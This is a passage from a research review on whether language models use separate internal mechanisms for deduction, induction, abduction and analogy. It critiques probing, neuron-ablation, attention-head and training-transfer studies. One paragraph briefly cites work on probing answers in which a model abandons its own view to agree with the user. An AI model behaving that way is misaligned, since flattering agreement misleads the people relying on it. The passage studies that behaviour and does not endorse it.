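A study of reasoning types should therefore include every type in every format, with the same subjects and vocabulary, and test each probe on a format it has never seen. Some of the cells could look like this:

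| Type | Information given | Completion | True or false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Everyone at the Leeds depot drives a van. Ann works at Leeds. | Ann drives a … (van) | Ann drives a van. (true) |
| Induction | Ann, Bob and Cal work at Leeds. All three drive vans. Dee also works at Leeds. | Dee probably drives a … (van) | Dee probably drives a bus. (false) |
| Abduction | Everyone at Leeds drives a van. Everyone at York drives a bus. Ann drives a van. | Ann probably works at … (Leeds) | Ann probably works at York. (false) |
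| Analogy | At Leeds, Ann trained Bob. At York, Cal trained Dee. | Ann's counterpart at York is … (Cal) | Ann's counterpart at York is Cal. (true) |

A third format could offer four options. The researcher would train the probe on two formats, test it on the remaining one, and repeat until each format had served as the test. Neuroscientists call this kind of test cross-condition generalization performance. *Neural representational geometries reflect behavioral differences in monkeys and recurrent neural networks* used it to judge whether neurons represent a variable abstractly.

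With this design, removing the effect of format doesn't remove the effect of type. Suppose a component's average activation is 12 for deduction and 10 for analogy when the model completes a sentence, and 6 and 4 when it answers true or false. The averages for the two formats are 11 and 5. Subtracting each format's average from the activations in that format leaves deduction at +1 and analogy at −1 in both.

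The possible explanations then predict different results. In this table, a type's vector separates success from failure, as in Wang and Lei's study, but comes from one format and one subject at a time:

| Explanation | Probe for type, on a new format | Which vectors are alike | What a deduction vector improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each type has its own mechanism | Well above 25% | Those for the same type | Deduction in every format, and other types much less |
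| The model has a mechanism for each format | About 25% | Those from the same format | Every type, but only in the vector's own format |
| The model has a mechanism for each content domain | About 25% | Those from the same subject | Every type, but only on the vector's own subject |
| All the types share one mechanism | Could be anything from 25% to 100% | All of them | Every type in every format |

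Testing the prediction about content domains requires a second set of problems on another subject, such as numbers. Steering also needs to work better than adding random vectors of the same length.

The example cells aren't ready to use. "Probably" appears only in induction and abduction, and "counterpart" only in analogy, so a probe could use these words to identify the type in any format. A simple check is to train a classifier on word counts alone. Noël did this for the test-recognition data, and the classifier scored 0.993, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. If word counts can identify the reasoning type in a new format, a probe's success there is little evidence that the model represents the type itself. The researcher should also vary the wording within each format. Noël estimated that comparing models reliably would take about nine wordings, even on a generous assumption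 about how much the models differ.

A probe's failure on a new format isn't conclusive either. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, probes trained on ordinary kinds of truth performed close to chance on answers in which a model abandoned its own view to agree with the user. But a probe trained on all the kinds together worked well on every one, so there was a shared direction that the narrower training had not found. A researcher whose probe fails should train it on more formats before concluding that the model has no general representation of deduction.

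A successful probe would also be inconclusive, since a model may not use the information the probe detects. Its activations could distinguish deductions from analogies even if the same attention heads solve both. Steering or disabling those heads would then affect both types of problem. The last row of the table therefore allows any probe accuracy.

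## Comparing the categories by shared components and ablation

Probes can't show whether two types of reasoning use the same components. To find out, researchers can identify the components that matter for each of many tasks, count how many each pair of tasks shares, and then disable one task's components while the model performs another. The largest experiment of this kind found divisions between content domains, but it didn't compare types of reasoning.

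### Forty-six tasks in four domains

In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues asked whether language models divide their work the way the human brain does. They sorted 46 tasks into four domains, each of which neuroscientists associate with a different brain network. Every problem had a second version with a different right answer:

| Domain | Tasks | Original | Changed version |
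|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | The keys on the table … (are) | The key on the table … (is) |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 132 − 129 = … (3) | 130 − 129 = … (1) |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | A hollow rubber duck dropped into a bath … (floats) | A heavy iron chain dropped into a pool … (sinks) |
| Social reasoning | 9 | Ali just won the competition. Ali feels … (joyful) | Ali just lost the competition. Ali feels … (sad) |

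The researchers used six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. They kept a task for a model only if the model got both versions right at least 60% of the time. Guessing would get both right 25% of the time.

They then used attribution patching to score every neuron on every task:

attribution = (activation on the original − activation on the changed version) × gradient

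The gradient measures how much a small increase in the neuron's activation would strengthen the model's preference for the original answer. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 after "keys" and 1 after "key", and its gradient is 0.5. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.5 = 1. Another neuron might respond to the plural just as strongly but have a gradient of zero, and therefore a score of zero, because nothing later in the model depends on it.

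The researchers calculated the scores at the last token before the answer and summed them over all the problems in each task. They then kept the top 0.1% of neurons for each task, which was 1,311 to 2,523 neurons depending on the model.

### How much the tasks share

The average Jaccard overlap was 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. All six models showed the difference. The researchers also had an algorithm sort the tasks into four groups using only these overlaps. Its groups closely matched the four domains, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.78 (1 means identical groupings, and 0 is the agreement expected by chance).

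A Jaccard overlap of 12.9% may sound small, but two random sets of this size would have an overlap of only about 0.05%. It helps to convert the overlap into the share of one task's neurons that also belong to the other task. For sets of equal size with overlap J, this share is 2J/(1 + J):

| Pair of tasks | Jaccard overlap | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 12.9% | 23% |
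| Different domains | 3.0% | 6% |
| Random sets | 0.05% | 0.1% |

The domains are real groupings, since their tasks share far more neurons than expected by chance. But two tasks in the same domain typically share less than a quarter of their top neurons, so a domain is not a single mechanism that all its tasks use.

The boundaries also depend on how many neurons the researchers include:

| Neurons kept for each task | Expected by chance | Same domain | Different domains |
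|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.03% | 12.8% | 2.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 12.9% | 3.0% |
| 1% | 0.5% | 9.8% | 4.7% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 14.1% | 10.2% |

With the strictest cutoff, tasks in the same domain overlap 5.4 times as much as tasks in different domains, but only 1.4 times as much with the loosest. Han and colleagues point out that larger sets overlap more by chance, but chance accounts for only 2.6 of the 10.2 points in the last row. The models seem to have a specialised group of neurons for each domain and many other, less specialised neurons that several domains use.

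### Disabling one task's neurons during another

To test the neurons' effects directly, the researchers ran ablations on all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. For each pair, they ran the model on a problem from the second task but replaced the activations of the first task's top neurons with their values from the changed version of that problem. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points on average when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't.

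| Domain of the ablated neurons | Loss on other tasks in that domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

The result for social reasoning was not statistically significant (p = 0.074). The overall figure of 25.9 points mostly reflects formal reasoning, which supplies 380 of the 580 same-domain pairs because it has the most tasks. If each domain counted equally, the average would be 19.1 points.

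These losses are also larger than they would be if the researchers had simply removed the neurons' contributions. Activations from the changed version push the model towards the wrong answer. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B, the researchers also tried replacing each activation with its average value, which is more like the effect of brain damage:

| Domain | Loss with values from the changed version | Loss with average values |
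|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points |

Setting the neurons to average values still did more harm within each domain than outside it, where the loss was 0.6 points for all four domains. The domain boundaries therefore don't depend on the ablation method. But the model could still solve most of the problems without these neurons' usual signals, perhaps because other components carry the same information.

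### Testing whether vocabulary explains the domains

Tasks in the same domain often use similar words. Social problems mention people and feelings, for example, while physical problems mention objects and materials. A model could therefore use similar neurons for two social tasks because they share vocabulary, even if it solved them in different ways.

Han and colleagues tested this in two ways. They first repeated the analysis on the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 124 million parameters. It can do the language tasks but not the others, getting both versions right 77% of the time in language but only 3% in formal, 5% in physical and 9% in social reasoning. The last three scores are below the 25% expected from guessing because GPT-2 tended to give the same answer to both versions.

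GPT-2 showed a weak grouping by domain, almost entirely because of the language tasks. Without them, the remaining domains were barely distinguishable (p = 0.05). The researchers concluded that the divisions among the reasoning domains appear only in models that can solve the problems.

GPT-2 is also smaller than the other models. It has about 37,000 neurons, so the top 0.1% is only 37 neurons per task, and overlaps between such small sets are noisy. An early training checkpoint of one of the large models would be a better control, because it would have the same number of neurons but less ability.

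The second test measured how similar the prompts themselves were. The researchers used four measures, grouped the tasks by each one, and compared the results with the four domains:

| Basis for grouping the tasks | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning (SBERT) | 0.39 |
| Average word meaning (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Word counts | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own input vectors | 0.04 |

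None of the measures recovered the domains as well as shared neurons did. In a regression, being in the same domain still predicted neuron overlap after the researchers controlled for similar wording with any of the four measures. But the coefficient was only 0.14 with SBERT, the richest measure of meaning, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 with the others. Similar meaning therefore explains some of the overlap, and a better measure might explain more.

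These measures cover the prompts but not the answers. Since the researchers scored neurons just before the answer, some of the shared neurons may help produce a particular kind of word. For example, the answer is a number in most arithmetic tasks and several code tasks, and an emotion in many social tasks. Having the model answer every task with an option letter would help separate the reasoning from the choice of word.

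### Where deduction fits

The formal domain includes nine arithmetic tasks, seven tasks on code and algorithms, and four logic tasks. It therefore groups deduction with tasks that are closer to induction, such as completing the number sequence "9, ?, 2, 1, 0, 0", where the model has to infer the rule (halve the number and round down).

If the logic tasks shared as many neurons with the number sequences as with each other, that would be evidence against a separate mechanism for deduction. But Han and colleagues don't report separate overlaps for logic, arithmetic and code. Their clustering couldn't reveal smaller groups either, because they fixed the number of groups at four.

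The average overlap within formal reasoning, 14.2%, could hide a large difference between pairs of the same kind of task and pairs of different kinds. Of the 190 pairs of formal tasks, 63 are of the same kind, such as two arithmetic tasks, and 127 are of different kinds. If the same-kind pairs had an average overlap of 30%, the others would average only 6.4%, much closer to the 3.1% that formal tasks share with other domains.

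In three of the four logic tasks, the method is also likely to miss the neurons that work out what follows and to find those that process the question. In one task, the original problem is "U or W. Not U. Which is right, not-W or W?" The changed version replaces "right" with "wrong". The premises are the same, so W follows in both versions. A neuron that represents "W follows" should have the same activation both times, which gives it an attribution score of zero. A neuron that responds to the word "wrong" could score highly.

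Two of the physical tasks also change only the question, for example from "easier to stack" to "harder to stack". If the logic tasks shared more neurons with these two than with arithmetic, the top neurons for logic would probably have more to do with the question than with deduction.

The other logic task changes "some" to "all" in the proposed conclusion, which does affect whether the conclusion follows. It is a better test of deduction, but it is only one of 46 tasks.

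The comparison with the brain is also uncertain for logic. Han and colleagues assigned logic to the multiple-demand network, but Kean and colleagues detected no extra activity in that network for harder syllogisms. If the models group logic with arithmetic, they may differ from the brain in this respect. Han and colleagues acknowledge that no one has tested many of their tasks on people in a scanner, and they call their assignments hypotheses.

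The other domains involve different kinds of inference too. In one social task, Ali goes to the gym every day, and the question is what Ali wants. Inferring that Ali wants to exercise is a form of abduction, because it explains the behaviour. Predicting that a rubber duck will float applies general knowledge to a particular case, as deduction does. Reasoning type and content domain vary together in this experiment, so the results can't show how much each contributes.

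### Grammar compared with other uses of language

An earlier study of smaller models, *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025), found a less distinct boundary around language. It compared "formal" tasks, which required correct grammar, word forms or word categories (such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet"), with "functional" tasks, which required using language to recall facts, reason about numbers or keep track of a situation. Under these definitions, formal reasoning is a functional task.

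The researchers studied five base models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. For each task, they looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 85% of the model's performance. They then compared these circuits in two ways: by their Jaccard overlap and by how well one task's circuit could perform another task. They call the second measure cross-task faithfulness:

F = (c − b) / (a − b)

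Here a is the intact model's score on a task, b is its score when all its connections carry information from the changed version, and c is its score when only the other task's circuit works normally. Suppose the intact model favours the right answer by 4 points and the fully changed one favours the wrong answer by 4. If letting the other task's circuit work normally reduces the preference for the wrong answer to 3.1 points, F is 0.9/8, or about 0.11.

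| Circuits compared | Median overlap | Median cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Two formal tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on direction |

The overlaps provide little evidence of a separate system for grammar. Cross-task faithfulness does separate the two groups, and when the researchers clustered the tasks by this measure, all the formal tasks fell into one cluster. The separation was clearer when they traced components or individual neurons instead of connections. But a cross-task faithfulness of 0.11 means that one grammar circuit recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another grammar task.

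The measures can disagree because overlap counts every connection equally, whereas faithfulness depends on how much each connection affects the output. Two circuits of 100 connections that share 10 have an overlap of only 0.05. But if those 10 account for most of each circuit's performance, either circuit might perform the other's task well. For this reason, Hanna and colleagues regard faithfulness as a valid measure of similarity. They also warn that it can be misleadingly high if a circuit leaves out components that make the right answer less likely.

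Some of the overlaps suggest smaller groups. Naming a country's capital and naming the country from its capital had an overlap of 0.43. Three tasks that involve keeping track of people or objects averaged 0.27. But two tasks about numbers don't necessarily share a circuit. Simple arithmetic, which the researchers tested only in Llama-3-8B, didn't overlap especially strongly with choosing a later year to complete "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18".

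Near-duplicate tasks can also raise the average for a group. In the study of 46 tasks, three of the eight language tasks test agreement between a word such as "this" or "these" and a noun. This may be one reason those language tasks seemed more unified than the grammar tasks here.

### Attention heads for eight functions

Reasoning can also be divided by the steps of a solution. In *Cognitive Mirrors*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for attention heads that specialise in eight functions: retrieving information from the prompt, recalling knowledge, understanding meaning, understanding grammar, calculation, inference, logical reasoning and decision-making.

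The questions came from existing datasets. GPT-4o broke each one into subquestions and labelled each subquestion with a single function. Three annotators then checked the labels and changed some, leaving 3,402 subquestions. For example, a problem about a discounted newspaper subscription became two retrieval steps (finding the price and the discount) and two calculation steps.

The labels overlap, which makes it harder to compare kinds of reasoning. The instructions to GPT-4o described "inference" as drawing conclusions from evidence by following logical rules, and "logical reasoning" as drawing conclusions from premises by following the rules of logic. Either label would fit a syllogism. The heads for inference, logical reasoning and decision-making had similar importance rankings, but this could be due to the overlap between the labels.

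To find the heads, Ma and colleagues trained a classifier to predict a subquestion's function from the outputs of all the heads, then measured how much each head contributed to the prediction. They nearly silenced the top heads for each function and, for comparison, the same number of random heads. Their "accuracy" is the share of answers that stayed similar to the model's original answers, so it doesn't directly measure correctness.

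In Llama-3.1-8B, silencing the heads for a function usually changed far more answers than silencing random heads. But in at least four of the 48 combinations of model and function, the random heads did as much harm or more:

| Model and function | Answers unchanged, random heads silenced | Answers unchanged, function's heads silenced |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | 85% | 8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, logical reasoning | 55% | 5% |
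| Llama-3.1-8B, calculation | 83% | 66% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, calculation | 70% | 80% |
| Qwen3-8B, logical reasoning | 20% | 22% |
| Yi-1.5-6B, knowledge recall | 38% | 41% |
| Yi-1.5-6B, calculation | 44% | 44% |

Judging by the reported percentages, the logical reasoning test set appears to have 64 questions, so the difference in Qwen3-8B would be a single answer. Silencing random heads changed about 80% of that model's logic answers, which left little room for silencing the selected heads to have a larger effect. The researchers report no error bars.

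To check whether the heads are specific to one function, Ma and colleagues also silenced the retrieval heads and tested recall, and the reverse, in two models:

| Heads silenced | Llama-3.1-8B, retrieval | Llama-3.1-8B, recall | Qwen3-8B, retrieval | Qwen3-8B, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 85% | 84% | 75% | 54% |
| Retrieval | 8% | 33% | 38% | 58% |
| Recall | 75% | 38% | 71% | 30% |

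Qwen3-8B shows a double dissociation. Llama-3.1-8B doesn't on this measure, because silencing its retrieval heads changed slightly more recall answers than silencing its recall heads did. On a second measure of how much the answers changed, silencing the recall heads impaired recall more. There is no similar comparison between logical reasoning and inference.

*Investigating the Functional Roles of Attention Heads in Vision Language Models* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2025), a later study by several of the same researchers, covers models that process both images and text. The researchers averaged their results over five runs, added significance tests and changed the categories. "Math reasoning" now included operations based on logic, whereas the earlier study had treated logic and calculation as separate functions. In both studies, the researchers chose the list of functions first and then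 looked for heads to match it, so finding such heads doesn't show that either list is the best way to divide the model.

### Abstract relations and specific details

A mechanism for a type of reasoning should respond to how things are related and ignore details that don't affect the answer. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) tested whether models reason this way about everyday situations. In one problem, a painting is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the model has to say where the painting is. The answer is still north, and it would be the same if the painting were replaced with a mountain.

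People were surprisingly sensitive to such details. For example, 79% recognised that coffee on a table gets colder when someone turns on the stove, but fewer than 1% gave the same answer for stew. Overall, 142 people answered 71% of the main set of problems correctly. Gemma-4-12B, the model that best matched their pattern of answers, got 61% right.

The researchers wrote six variations of each problem to sort the model's attention heads. Three changed the relation, such as from "north" to "south", and three changed a detail, such as from "painting" to "mountain". They patched one head at a time with its output from a variation. They classed the head as abstraction-sensitive if changes to the relation affected the answer more, and as content-sensitive if changes to the detail did.

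Studdiford and Lupyan then disabled the top heads of each kind. Disabling content-sensitive heads made the model's answers much less like people's. Disabling abstraction-sensitive heads had less effect than disabling random heads. They conclude that the model gives humanlike answers mainly by matching patterns in the content, although it also represents abstract relations.

The main measure was similarity to people, including their mistakes, so this result doesn't show that abstraction-sensitive heads are unimportant for correct reasoning. A head that helped the model answer correctly that the stew gets colder would make it less like people, so removing that head could improve the match. In a separate analysis of 15 models, disabling content-sensitive heads also reduced accuracy more than disabling abstraction-sensitive or random ones, but the statistical evidence was much weaker.

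Layer depth could explain some of the difference. Content-sensitive heads tended to be in earlier layers, where a disruption can affect all later layers. The researchers chose the random heads from all the remaining heads, without matching them by layer. Matching the layers would show whether ablating the content-sensitive heads does more harm because of their function or their position.

The pattern may also differ in models that reason more accurately. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87% on the same problems, and their answers were less like people's. The researchers didn't examine the mechanisms inside those two models.

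### Which divisions have causal support

The causal evidence is strongest for a division between language and the three reasoning domains. Disabling the neurons for language tasks had almost no effect on the other domains, and Hanna and colleagues found a weaker separation in different models with a different method. The division between formal and physical reasoning is also well supported, although 16 of the 20 formal tasks involve arithmetic, code or algorithms. The evidence for a separate social domain is weaker, and the evidence for separate retrieval and recall heads is consistent in only one of the two models tested.

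None of these experiments disabled the components for deduction and then tested induction, or the reverse. The method that Han and colleagues used could make this comparison with tasks such as these:

| | Numbers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Every number in the box is a multiple of 7. The next one out is between 20 and 25. It is … (21) | Everyone on the night shift is afraid of dogs. Tom works the night shift. When a dog comes in, Tom feels … (scared) |
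| Induction | The first numbers out of the box are 7, 35 and 49. The next one out is between 20 and 25. It is … (21) | Ann, Raj and Lee work the night shift, and all three are afraid of dogs. Tom works the night shift. When a dog comes in, Tom feels … (scared) |

One changed version would use multiples of 6, which makes the answer 24, and the other would use people who are fond of dogs, which makes Tom happy. These edits change the evidence instead of the question, so neurons that help work out the answer can receive high scores.

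Suppose a researcher disables the neurons for deduction about numbers. This should harm deduction about people more than induction about numbers if the model divides its work by reasoning type, and the reverse if it divides its work by content domain. The researcher should also test attention heads and earlier positions in the prompt, because the deduction circuits that others have traced consist mostly of heads that find and move information before the model answers.

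## Testing whether training on one kind of reasoning carries over to the others

Another way to look for shared mechanisms is to train a model on one type of reasoning and test it on the others. If deduction and induction share a mechanism, training on deduction should improve that mechanism and so raise the model's induction scores. If they have separate mechanisms, only its deduction scores should rise.

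Neither inference is safe. Training on deduction can also teach a model to follow an answer format, write longer solutions or check its work, all of which help with other problems. Suppose a model has separate mechanisms for the two types, but also has to put every answer in the right format:

| | Deduction correct | Induction correct | Format correct | Deduction score | Induction score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
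| Before training | 75% | 50% | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| After training on deduction | 90% | 50% | 100% | 90% | 50% |

The induction score rises by 10 points, although the induction mechanism hasn't changed.

Training can also create a new mechanism, such as a general procedure for trying out possibilities. In that case the two types of reasoning would share a mechanism after training but not before. A lack of transfer is also ambiguous, because training on deduction might improve only how the model reads logical formulas and leave a shared mechanism unchanged, or it might overwrite something that induction needs.

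### Three kinds of symbolic puzzle

Cao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Fundamental Reasoning Paradigms Induce Out-of-Domain Generalization in Language Models*, trained models on puzzles with no real-world content. Simple versions look like this:

- Deduction: find truth values that make every formula true. For "A or B" and "not A", the answer is that A is false and B is true.
- Induction: continue a number sequence. After 2, 4, 3, 6, 5 comes 10, because the rule is to double and then subtract one.
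- Abduction: start from a goal and work backwards. If "L or M" implies B, then B is true when L is true.

Two larger teacher models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3-30B, wrote solutions to thousands of these puzzles. Two student models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, then learned from solutions to either one type of puzzle or a mix of all three.

The researchers used four training methods. Full fine-tuning changes all of a model's parameters, and LoRA learns a compact adjustment to each existing weight matrix. "Up-scaling" inserts 12 new layers, and "upcycling" adds a second feed-forward block to every other layer. In these last two methods, training changes only the added parts. Any transfer they produce therefore starts in parts that the original model didn't have, so it is weak evidence about how work was divided within that model.

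### Gains within and between types

These are the percentages of test puzzles that the students solved after upcycling with the Qwen teacher's solutions:

| Training | Llama: deduction | Llama: induction | Llama: abduction | Qwen: deduction | Qwen: induction | Qwen: abduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 32 | 2 | 80 | 67 | 35 |
| Deduction | 47 | 40 | 6 | 92 | 73 | 35 |
| Induction | 26 | 64 | 6 | 89 | 77 | 11 |
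| Abduction | 42 | 36 | 35 | 75 | 62 | 46 |
| All three | 58 | 58 | 34 | 87 | 69 | 51 |

Training on each type of reasoning improved that type most, as we would expect if the mechanisms were separate. But abduction training raised Llama's deduction score by 28 points, almost as much as deduction training did. This suggests that the two types share a mechanism, although the gain could also come from similar content, since the deduction and abduction puzzles both use logical formulas and require truth values as answers, while the induction puzzles use numbers. In the Qwen student, abduction training slightly reduced the deduction score.

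Cao and colleagues call deduction a "universal donor" because training on it helped the other types most often. In their full results, deduction training improved 19 of 32 scores on the other two types, compared with 15 for induction and 12 for abduction. But many of these gains are tiny, and each test had only 100 puzzles, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. One score they cite as successful transfer, 34.67% on abduction, is slightly below the untrained model's 35.33%. In the Llama results above, training on the other types improved deduction more than deduction training improved them.

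The amount of training also differed. The Qwen teacher's solutions came to 23 million tokens for deduction, 48 million for induction and 136 million for abduction.

### When training makes a model worse

The Llama teacher solved only 33% of the deduction puzzles, 55% of the induction puzzles and 16% of the abduction puzzles, and the researchers didn't filter out its wrong solutions. The Qwen student was already better than this teacher at all three types, and learning from it usually did harm. Averaged over the four training methods, its scores changed by these amounts:

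| Training | Deduction | Induction | Abduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deduction | −39 points | −3 points | −21 points |
| Induction | −20 points | −6 points | −7 points |
| Abduction | −36 points | −2 points | −20 points |

Faulty training on deduction and faulty training on abduction did nearly the same damage, and neither did much harm to induction. If deduction and abduction had separate mechanisms, each kind of training should have harmed mainly the kind of reasoning it targeted. A shared mechanism for handling formulas would explain the pattern better.

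A change in habits might also explain it. The Llama teacher wrote shorter solutions than the Qwen teacher. A student that learned to stop searching early would do badly on formulas with many possible assignments but might still be able to continue a number sequence.

### Gains on ordinary questions

The researchers also tested the students on five sets of questions in ordinary language, including detective puzzles and logic problems. This table gives the average score for the best of the four training methods:

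| Student and teacher | No training | Deduction | Induction | Abduction | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama student, Llama teacher | 55.4% | 58.7% | 57.6% | 56.8% | 56.1% |
| Llama student, Qwen teacher | 55.4% | 54.8% | 56.1% | 59.2% | 58.5% |
| Qwen student, Llama teacher | 68.4% | 70.1% | 69.5% | 69.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen student, Qwen teacher | 68.4% | 71.0% | 70.6% | 67.2% | 68.8% |

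Cao and colleagues conclude that deduction transfers best, but for the Llama student this depends on the teacher. Deduction training gave the best result with the Llama teacher but the worst with the Qwen teacher, where abduction training gave the best. The student's original mechanisms were the same in both cases, so they can't explain why the ranking changed.

Training on the type of reasoning a task requires didn't reliably help either. Cao and colleagues report that abduction training was the worst preparation for the detective puzzles, which require abduction. But the Qwen student scored highest on those puzzles, at 47.8%, after abduction training with the Llama teacher.

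### Four types in an invented world

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity*, included analogy as well. They trained a small transformer from scratch on stories in which objects change hands and people have family relationships. The four types of question were:

- Deduction: who has the red ball at the end?
- Abduction: which event is missing from the story?
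- Induction: what is the rule for naming a relationship, given several examples of it?
- Analogy: Ann is to Bob as Cal is to whom?

Zhu and colleagues then trained the model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They compared 15 ways of distributing the practice problems across difficulty levels. Deduction and abduction tended to improve together, as did induction and analogy. The researchers attribute these pairings to shared components of reasoning.

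The types in each pair also shared a subject, since deduction and abduction were about objects, while induction and analogy were about families. Every version of the training included all four types, so the correlations can't show that practice on one type improved another. A test of that would need to train models on one type at a time, and include deductions about families and inductions about objects to separate type from content.

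### Merging three specialists

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond 'Aha!'*, designed the puzzles that Cao and colleagues later adapted. They used reinforcement learning to turn copies of Qwen2.5 into specialists in deduction, induction and abduction. They then merged the specialists by adding up their parameters:

Θ_merged = λ_d Θ_d + λ_i Θ_i + λ_a Θ_a

Each Θ is the full list of a model's parameters, and each λ is the weight given to one specialist. Hu and colleagues chose the weights that performed best, which were 1.0 for deduction, 0.2 for induction and 0.1 for abduction. Dividing each weight by their total of 1.3, as merging software often does, gives 77%, 15% and 8%, so the merged model is mostly the deduction specialist.

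They tested the models on five sets of mathematics problems, one set of coding problems and one set of science questions:

| Model | 7B: mathematics | 7B: all seven | 32B: mathematics | 32B: all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 38.8% | 35.3% | 46.9% | 44.6% |
| Deduction specialist | 39.9% | 36.7% | 51.2% | 48.1% |
| Induction specialist | 39.8% | 37.0% | 49.6% | 46.9% |
| Abduction specialist | 39.4% | 36.5% | 49.3% | 46.6% |
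| Merged model | 41.0% | 37.8% | 51.3% | 48.1% |
| At least one specialist correct | 49.9% | – | 57.7% | – |

The smaller merged model beat all three specialists, but the larger one only tied with the deduction specialist. At 7B, the three specialists improved by similar amounts overall, from 1.2 to 1.7 points. Wang and Lei's three steering vectors likewise all helped about equally with mathematical word problems. Some of the specialists' gain may come from getting better at something general, such as following the answer format, which the training also rewarded.

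Successful merging doesn't show that the three abilities depend on different parameters. Suppose deduction training raises one parameter by 2 and induction training raises a different parameter by 2. Averaging the two trained models raises each parameter by 1, keeping half of each change. If both types of training raise the same parameter by 2, the merged model keeps the whole change. Either merged model could beat the original. The changes would cancel only if the two types of training pushed the same parameter in opposite directions.

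Averaging models might also help by itself, by reducing the effects of random variation in training. To check this, Hu and colleagues could merge three deduction models trained on different random samples of puzzles. If the result performed as well as a merge of models trained on different types of reasoning, the benefit wouldn't depend on combining types.

The 7B specialists mostly solved the same problems, since each solved about 80% of the problems that any of them solved. Between them they solved 49.9% of all the problems, whereas three models that each solved 40% independently would solve 78%. Hu and colleagues see the last row of the table as evidence that the specialists complement one another, but any model solves more problems in three attempts than in one, so the fair comparison would be three attempts by a single specialist.

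### Guessing and checking as "deduction"

To find out whether the specialists had learned the intended types of reasoning, Hu and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, label sentences in the specialists' written solutions. Sentences counted as deduction if they proposed a hypothesis, as in "Suppose x is even, then...", or if they checked or corrected earlier work.

This isn't what philosophers mean by deduction. Proposing a hypothesis is closer to abduction. Salimi and colleagues note in their survey that Peirce considered abduction the only kind of inference that introduces new ideas. Checking can help with any type of reasoning. The instructions for labelling abduction also included testing a hypothesis, finding a contradiction and revising the hypothesis, so the same sentence could count as both deduction and abduction.

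The trained models produced more "deduction" by this measure than the original model did. But guessing and checking more often is a general habit that could improve other types of reasoning even if they share no mechanism for inference.

### A task that needs none of the three types

A control task can show how much of a gain comes from training in general. An older experiment, *LIME* (2021), shows why this matters. It introduced three string puzzles modelled on Peirce's three types of reasoning. Each puzzle has a rule such as "X X Y", a list of substitutions (X is p, Y is q) and the result, "p p q". The model is given two of these parts and has to produce the third. *LIME* describes Peirce's types only as inspiration for the puzzles.

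Wu, Li and Liang (2022), in *Insights into Pre-training via Simpler Synthetic Tasks*, trained a small transformer on these puzzles and then on six practical tasks, such as summarising articles and translating computer code. They measured how much of the benefit of ordinary pretraining on text each kind of preparation provided:

| Preparation | Share of the benefit |
|---|---|
| The three *LIME* puzzles | 67% |
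| Deleting repeated tokens from a sequence | 65% |
| Copying a sequence | 46% |
| Random weights with the averages and spreads of a pretrained model's weights | 39% |

Training a model to delete repeats worked almost as well as training it on all three "types of reasoning". Even the random weights helped, although they contain no learned circuit. These results come from a model that started with random weights, so the shares could be quite different for a model that can already reason.

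In *CEDAR-GRPO*, Salimi, Parnian and colleagues (2026) tested more capable models. They trained one copy of each model on abduction and, as a control, another on a mixture of deductive and general reasoning problems, with a similar number of examples and the same answer format. Across 11 new tasks, abduction training raised Qwen3-4B's average by 5.9 points, while the mixture lowered it by 0.8. For a 7B DeepSeek model, the changes were +3.8 and −1.7 points.

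They conclude that the abductive data made the difference. But four of the 11 tasks were controls they had labelled non-abductive, and these improved too. The other seven, which were abductive or related tasks, improved more on average, almost entirely because of one set of murder mysteries. Without that set, Qwen3-4B gained 4.3 points on the rest of the seven and 4.5 on the controls, and the DeepSeek model gained 1.1 and 1.2 respectively. The abductive data may just have been better training data overall, especially since the general mixture made both models worse.

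A better control would match the format and difficulty of the puzzles but require none of the three types of reasoning. For example, the model could read a set of logical formulas and mark each letter "true" if it appears more than twice and "false" otherwise. This task doesn't require the model to work out what the formulas imply. Following the instruction is still, strictly speaking, deduction in Peirce's sense, so no control can be completely free of deduction.

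The researcher would train copies of one model on deduction, induction, abduction and the control. Each copy should start at about the same accuracy on its own task and see the same number of tokens, in correct solutions of similar length. The transfer from deduction to induction is then:

specific transfer = induction gain after deduction training − induction gain after control training

If deduction training raises the induction score by 12 points and control training raises it by 10, only 2 points are specific to deduction.

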